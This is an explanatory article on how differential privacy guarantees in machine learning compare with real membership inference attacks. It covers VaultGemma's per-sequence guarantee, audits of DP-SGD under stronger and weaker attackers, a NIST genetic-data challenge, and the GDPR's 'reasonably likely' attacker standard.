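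Adding up the ε of each training run often overstates the total leakage. Suppose a company fine-tunes its model on the same customers' records every month, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 each time. After a year, addition gives ε = 12. If each run leaks like a single Gaussian release, then by Jayaraman and colleagues' formula for combining such releases, the year's runs together leak only √12 times as much as one run, measured by the distance between the bell curves. The total ε is then about 4 at the same δ, and the exact limit on advantage is about 0.36. By either calculation, the guarantee of ε = 1 no longer holds for a customer whose records went into every run.

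Pretraining on public data saves privacy budget because the model learns general skills there and needs the private data only for the last stage. The choice of public data also matters. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* reports that choosing the mix of public sources to suit the private task, with differential privacy, reduced a language model's perplexity (its uncertainty about the next word) on mathematical web pages by about 13% at ε = 1, compared with an equal mix.

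When only the fine-tuning is differentially private, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. The *VaultGemma* report warns that this gives a false sense of security if people take "private" to describe the whole model, which may have memorised personal details during pretraining that private fine-tuning doesn't erase. For someone whose text was in the public pretraining data, the generic bound puts no limit on membership advantage, whatever ε the developer reports for fine-tuning.

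### A language model with a guarantee

VaultGemma avoids this problem because Google used differential privacy from the start of pretraining. Its sampling also comes close to what its proof assumes. Training uses truncated Poisson sampling, which pads batches that are too small and trims those that are too large, and the privacy accounting is designed for this kind of sampling. VaultGemma uses the same definition of neighbouring datasets as Chua and colleagues, in which a blank replaces a record, so the number of records stays the same.

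Google states the guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The generic bound on an attacker's advantage is then 0.76 for telling whether the developer used a given sequence. For telling which of two sequences the developer used, ε can double, which raises the bound to 0.96.

The details of the run allow a much better estimate. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences. Each of the 100,000 steps used about 518,000 sequences, so a sequence entered about four batches on average. The noise σ was 0.614. Jayaraman and colleagues use an approximation that treats such a run as a single Gaussian release, with the two bell curves q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)) standard deviations apart. Here the separation is about 0.05, which gives a maximum advantage of about 0.019. The approximation is less reliable with so little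 noise, but this limit would have to be about 40 times too low to match the generic bound.

The guarantee covers one sequence at a time, and that matters more than the difference between these numbers. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, although most sources supplied their documents fewer than three times. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate sequence. For a text that appears seven times, ε is 14 and the generic bound is above 0.99999. The better estimate is at most seven times the figure for one sequence, or about 0.13. A long document takes up several sequences, and one person's name can appear in thousands. For anyone who appears in more than about 50 sequences, even the better estimate sets no limit.

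Other parts of the process can fall outside the guarantee. VaultGemma shares its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with Google's other models, and Google built that tokenizer without differential privacy. The developers also did many trial runs to choose settings, testing seven learning rates for each configuration. The stated ε matches the noise, batch size and number of steps of the final run. If the trials used the same data, a strict privacy calculation would include them too. They probably had little influence on the final weights, since they affected only a few settings.

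Fine-tuning adds further privacy loss. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses ε = 8 and ε = 16 per sequence for fine-tuning. If a developer fine-tuned VaultGemma at ε = 8, a sequence in both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data would have a total ε of up to 10.

Google trained Gemma 3, which is the same size as VaultGemma, without differential privacy. Gemma 3 therefore has no ε to put into the generic bound, and the only limit on an attacker's advantage is the maximum possible, 1. Google gave VaultGemma and the other Gemma models 50 tokens from each of about a million training texts and checked whether each model continued with the next 50. Only VaultGemma never did. This test measures copying, but a model that never copies a text can still reveal that it trained on it. To measure how much Gemma 3 reveals about membership, an outsider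 has to find non-members that resemble its training data and then attack the finished model.

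## What the bound assumes about the attacker

An outsider who attacks a finished model knows far less than the attacker that differential privacy allows for. When researchers audit DP-SGD with an attacker who only queries the model, they can measure an ε less than a tenth of the proven value, but they measure nearly the full value when they give the attacker everything the proof permits. A developer can rely on only part of this difference, because a better attack would remove some of it.

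### What the guarantee allows the attacker

Differential privacy must hold for every pair of datasets that differ in one record. The attacker may therefore know all the other records, or even have chosen them, and may use unlimited computing power. The proof for DP-SGD allows for an even stronger attacker, as the table shows.

| | Attacker in DP-SGD's proof | Someone who queries a deployed model |
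|---|---|---|
| Other training records | Knows all of them and may have chosen them | Knows roughly what kind of data they are |
| Training procedure | Knows the architecture, the settings and the initial weights | Knows what the developer has published |
| Training steps | Sees the model after every noisy update | Sees none of them |
| Disputed record | Can choose any gradient for it at each step | Has a real record |
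| Finished model | Has the weights | Sees answers, sometimes only text |

The attacker doesn't know the noise, and the usual proof also assumes that the choice of records for each batch stays secret.

The assumption in the first row follows from the definition and is deliberate, because older privacy rules depended on the dataset and attackers found ways around them. The assumption that the attacker sees every update comes only from the method of proof. According to *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021), the only known way to analyse DP-SGD for neural networks is to add up the leakage of all the steps, as if the developer had published the result of each one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that developers normally release only the final model.

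In federated learning, several parties train a model together by sending updates to a central server. The attacker assumed in the proof is fairly realistic here, because the server sees the updates and a dishonest participant can send any gradient.

### Weak attacks at very large ε

*Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019) was an early comparison of the bound with real attacks. Jayaraman and Evans trained models on 10,000 records at values of ε from 0.01 to 1,000 and attacked them with Yeom's loss attack and Shokri's shadow models. For a logistic regression on CIFAR-100 at ε = 1,000, the advantage was between 0.065 and 0.10, depending on the attack and the method of adding up ε. The generic bound at that ε is effectively 1.

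Without noise, the model classified 22.5% of its training photographs and 15.5% of new ones correctly, and the loss attack's advantage was only about 0.11, so the noise had little leakage to reduce. Most of the distance from the bound was therefore due to the model and the attacks. Jayaraman and Evans warned that stronger attacks could exist.

### Strengthening the attacker step by step

Nasr and colleagues tested which of the attacker's powers matter. They audited DP-SGD with six attackers of increasing strength.

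1. **Queries only.** The attacker takes a random record and says "member" if the model's loss on it is low. On CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 4, TPR was 1.7% and FPR was 0.2%, which gave a measured ε of 0.31. On handwritten digits the attack was hardly better than guessing.
2. **A crafted record.** The attacker trains shadow models and alters a record until their loss on it is high, so that training on it changes the model more. The measured ε rose on every dataset.
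3. **All intermediate models.** The attacker also sees the model throughout training, which helped only slightly. On shopping records with a proven ε of 2, the measured ε was 0.25.
4. **A new record at every step.** The attacker replaces the crafted record as training proceeds. The measured ε in the same setting rose to 0.37.
5. **A crafted gradient.** The attacker inserts a gradient directly, aimed at weights that otherwise barely change, and looks for its trace in them. With a proven ε of 1, the measured ε was 0.3.
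6. **A crafted dataset.** The attacker also chooses all the other records so that the initial model already labels them perfectly and their gradients vanish. The attacker sets the learning rate to zero, so the noise from one step doesn't disturb the next. With a proven ε of 4, the measured ε was 3.6.

With 1,000 trials, no measured ε could have exceeded 5.60.

The last result means that better mathematics can't reduce DP-SGD's ε much further without a different algorithm or a weaker assumed attacker. The jump from the fifth attacker to the sixth also shows how much the other records help hide one person. Their gradients vary in ways the attacker can't fully predict, and this variation acts as extra noise, but nobody knows how to account for it in a proof.

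### Attackers who see only the finished model

Audits that use only the finished model used to give low estimates of ε, no more than about 2 for a proven ε of 8. Annamalai and De Cristofaro raised these estimates in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) by choosing the model's initial weights. DP-SGD's proof holds for any initial weights, so an auditor may pick the worst. They first trained the model without privacy on similar data until ordinary records produced very small gradients, which made the canary's gradient stand out. The attacker saw only the finished model's loss on the canary.

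The table gives the measured ε for a proven ε of 10.

| Training | Ordinary initial weights | Worst-case initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, whole network | 3.41 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-10, whole network | 0.69 | 4.96 |
| CIFAR-10, last layer of a pretrained network | 7.69 | 8.30 |

With only 1,000 training records, the worst-case values rose to 7.21 for digits and 6.95 for CIFAR-10, so a record's membership seems harder to infer when the dataset is larger.

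The last row matters most in practice, because many developers start from a public network and train only its last layer on private data. In that setting, the audit measured more than three quarters of the proven ε even with ordinary initial weights. An attacker could also plausibly control the initial weights, since developers download pretrained models published by strangers.

These values are somewhat too high. When Dorseuil and colleagues recomputed the CIFAR-10 audit with a valid choice of threshold, the measured ε fell by 12% at a proven ε of 10 and by 74% at a proven ε of 1.

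Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, asked whether keeping the intermediate models secret protects privacy. Theorists have proved that it can for simple (convex) models, but for neural networks it depends on how often the record enters a batch.

Suppose the record is in every batch and the attacker puts its whole gradient, at the maximum length C, on a single weight that the other records barely move. After T steps the total push on that weight is T × C, while the independent noise adds up to only √T × σC. The push is therefore √T/σ times as large as the noise, the same ratio that an attacker who watched every step could achieve. Cebere and colleagues' audits matched the proven ε in this case, so hiding the intermediate models gave no extra privacy.

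This attack fell short of the proven ε when the record entered only some of the batches. Cebere and colleagues then let the attacker design the loss function as well, which closed the gap when batches were large compared with the noise. A gap remained when batches were small, and the researchers regard this as strong evidence that secrecy helps in that case, though less than for convex models.

*The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for how much a final model leaks, calculated as if the model were linear. Existing attacks on image and language models stay below this estimate, but the paper also includes artificial cases where the leakage exceeds it, so it can't replace a proof.

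A newer result shows how much such measurements depend on the available attacks. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* adds a filter to DP-SGD that removes suspicious records during training. The filter scores each record using only the privately trained model, which lets the researchers prove that ε stays the same. In audits with a broad set of published canaries, the measured ε fell to about 0, with negligible loss of accuracy. Either the filtered algorithm is more private than its proof implies, or the audits can't detect what it leaks. The researchers leave both possibilities open and call the measured ε a "moving target".

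### Three causes of the gap

A measured advantage can fall below the generic bound because the conversion from ε is loose, the attacker is weak, or the data are easier to protect than the worst case. An evaluator can separate the first cause from the other two by calculation.

At ε = 4, the generic bound on advantage is 0.96 and the bound computed from the noise is about 0.36, a difference due entirely to the conversion. The query-only attacker on CIFAR-10 had an advantage of 0.015 at the reported threshold, and the gap between 0.36 and 0.015 is due to the attacker and the data.

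Adding up the leakage of the steps can also give a loose bound. In Jayaraman and Evans's experiments, a model with ε = 10 under a modern accounting method had about the same accuracy and leakage as a model with ε = 500 under simple addition.

The choice of formula also affects audits, which infer ε from an attack's error rates. By the general formula, an attack with a TPR of 69% and an FPR of 31% implies an ε of at least 0.8. If the auditor knows that the algorithm behaves like a single Gaussian release, the same error rates imply an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 0.00001. Annamalai and De Cristofaro used the Gaussian conversion, while Nasr and colleagues used the general one in 2021, so part of the difference between their results comes from the choice of formula.

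A developer can limit the attacker's power to some extent. Computing all the gradients and publishing no intermediate models rules out attackers who insert gradients or watch the training. Publishing the weights or fine-tuning a stranger's model gives up some of that protection. The developer cannot control how skilled the attacker is.

The effect of the data is the hardest to rely on. Handwritten digits look alike, so adding or removing one barely changes the model. A hospital's records may be similar on average but still include a few patients whose records are unlike any others.

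### Modelling what the attacker doesn't know

A guarantee can also assume an attacker with less knowledge. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines "practical membership privacy" for an attacker who knows a pool of 2n records but not which n of them the developer drew at random for training. The attacker may use any method and any amount of computing power. For every record in the pool, seeing the model may change the odds of membership by at most a factor of e^ε′, where ε′ is the definition's privacy parameter.

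The exponential mechanism picks one option from a list at random and favours options with a low loss. For some pools, its calculated ε′ was only one seventy-fifth of ε. In those cases, an algorithm with ε = 7.5 has ε′ = 0.1. The generic bound on advantage at ε = 7.5 is 0.999, but no such attacker can be right more than 52.5% of the time, which is an advantage of 0.05.

Because the condition applies to each record, it excludes algorithms such as "name and shame", which expose one person and hide everyone else. But it protects only against an attacker who is uncertain about the other records. Lowy and colleagues prove that an algorithm can have a small ε′ and no finite ε. An attacker who learns which other records the developer used could then identify the last one with certainty, as happens with the algorithm that publishes only whether a total is odd or even.

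The value of ε′ also depends on the pool. In simulations of choosing a central point for a set of numbers, the protection weakened as the records became more spread out, because the pool was then more likely to contain outliers. This task is much simpler than training a neural network. The simulations help to explain why models with a large ε often resist attacks, but a developer can't use them to determine ε′ for a deployed network.

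### A red-team test on genetic data

NIST ran a challenge in 2025 in which outside teams attacked models trained on genetic data. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) describes the entry with the best overall score for membership inference. Four participants trained models to predict the seed colour of soybean plants from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker was the central server, which could query each participant's model and had the help of one dishonest participant.

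Bertoli's attack combined the outputs of seven simple attack models with the target's loss. A final classifier, trained on the dishonest participant's records, learned to weigh them. Bertoli compared the attack with a simplified version of LiRA that uses known non-members in place of shadow models, because the attacker had too little data to train any. The table gives the share of members found at an FPR of 1%.

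| Model | Combined attack | Simplified LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 46.2% | 92.3% |
| ε = 200 | 30.8% | 0% |
| ε = 10 | 0% | 0% |

An evaluator who had run only the simplified LiRA would have concluded that ε = 200 was enough. The numbers are rough because the test included only 13 members. The combined attack found four of them at ε = 200, which is consistent with a true rate between 9% and 61%.

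Both attacks identified no members at ε = 10, but the model had hardly learned anything. In a separate simulation of the joint training, accuracy was about 93% without privacy, between 80% and 85% at ε = 200, and between 16% and 47% at ε = 10. Guessing among the four colours gives about 25%. The experiment therefore can't show whether ε = 10 would protect members of a useful model. It was also an unusually hard case for private training because there were so few plants and so many gene variants.

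### Are realistic attacks a serious threat?

Jebreel and colleagues argue that the comparison is based on the wrong attacker. They reviewed 13 attacks, which researchers had tested in 61 attack-dataset combinations, and asked whether any met five conditions.

- The training data must allow an attacker to learn something sensitive and certain.
- The model's training accuracy must exceed its test accuracy by no more than 10 points.
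- Its test accuracy must be within 5% of the best known.
- At least 95% of the attacker's accusations must be right when one candidate in ten is a member.
- The attack must be affordable.

No attack met all the conditions. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge overfitting, 27 used models with a larger accuracy gap. Only 12 of 50 used a model with competitive accuracy, and only 16 of all 61 produced reliable accusations. Jebreel and colleagues object to losing any accuracy to defend against such weak threats, and point out that in healthcare even a drop of one percentage point can have serious consequences.

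The review's test of computational demand is stricter than it looks, because it counts any attack that needs two or more extra models as demanding, whatever their size. Training 256 copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier for LiRA takes about a day on one machine, which a determined attacker could manage. The review also covers only the models that researchers happened to attack, so a deployed model could still meet every condition.

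*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, by the same research group, provides better evidence from tests on well-trained models. The table shows how many members LiRA found on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%. The last column is for a variant that assumes the same spread of scores for every record.

| Model | Test accuracy | LiRA | LiRA, shared spread |
|---|---|---|---|
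| Usual test model | 93.6% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| The same measures and pretraining | 97.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

LiRA's success dropped slightly less than the paper's main comparison suggests, because the variant with a shared spread became the stronger attack once overfitting was under control. Even so, the best attack on the pretrained model identified only about one member in 120.

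The accusations also became less reliable. When thresholds were set on shadow models for an FPR of 0.001% and one candidate in ten was a member, on average 91% of accusations were correct against the model with stronger measures against overfitting, and 71% against the pretrained one. The share of correct accusations against pretrained models varied widely from one target model to the next, so an attacker couldn't know how far to trust a particular accusation.

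This is a good argument against treating LiRA's published success rates as the risk to an ordinary, well-trained model, but a weaker one against having a bound, because attacks improve, sometimes suddenly. In Annamalai and De Cristofaro's audit of a CIFAR-10 network, the measured ε rose from 0.69 to 4.96 when the auditor chose different initial weights, although the proven ε hadn't changed. Dodd and colleagues cite recent work in which LiRA was still improving on GPT-2 models with 256 reference models.

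A few people may also be far more exposed than an average success rate of 0.8% suggests, like some of the patients in Knolle and colleagues' clinical datasets. A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so the model also has to withstand attacks from later years, which only a proof covers.

However, the proof is useful only if ε is small, which is when models lose the most accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* cites results from about 2022 in which CIFAR-10 classifiers reached only about 60% accuracy at ε = 1 and needed ε ≈ 8 to exceed 80%, compared with over 99% without privacy. Jebreel and colleagues' complaint about lost accuracy is therefore strongest for the models whose generic bound would be informative, although pretraining on public data reduces the loss.

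### The attacker that regulators have in mind

Under Recital 26 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone assessing whether data can identify a person should consider the means "reasonably likely" to be used, taking account of cost, time and available technology, rather than the strongest conceivable attacker. According to Dodd and colleagues, the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion on AI models and 2025 guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office point to the same standard. They argue that TPR at a low FPR fits this standard better than average accuracy, because the concern is whether someone can confidently single out a few people.

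A realistic attacker has the access that the developer gives and the resources that a person or organisation might use. For a model behind a commercial service, the attacker has queries, public data and perhaps some shadow models. For a published model, the attacker has everything that can be computed from the weights. Such an attacker would rarely know every other patient in the training set or see each noisy update, except where several parties train a model together.

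Jebreel and colleagues take the recital's reference to cost to mean that an attack as expensive as training the target model is disproportionate. That may be right for a large language model, but a small hospital classifier can take minutes to train, and the people in its training data have the most to lose. The recital also mentions technological developments, so a developer can't consider only the attacks that exist today.

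A generic bound close to 1 doesn't show that a model fails the legal test, since that bound allows for a much stronger attacker. A failed attack doesn't show that a model passes unless the attack was about as strong as one a capable outsider would be likely to try.
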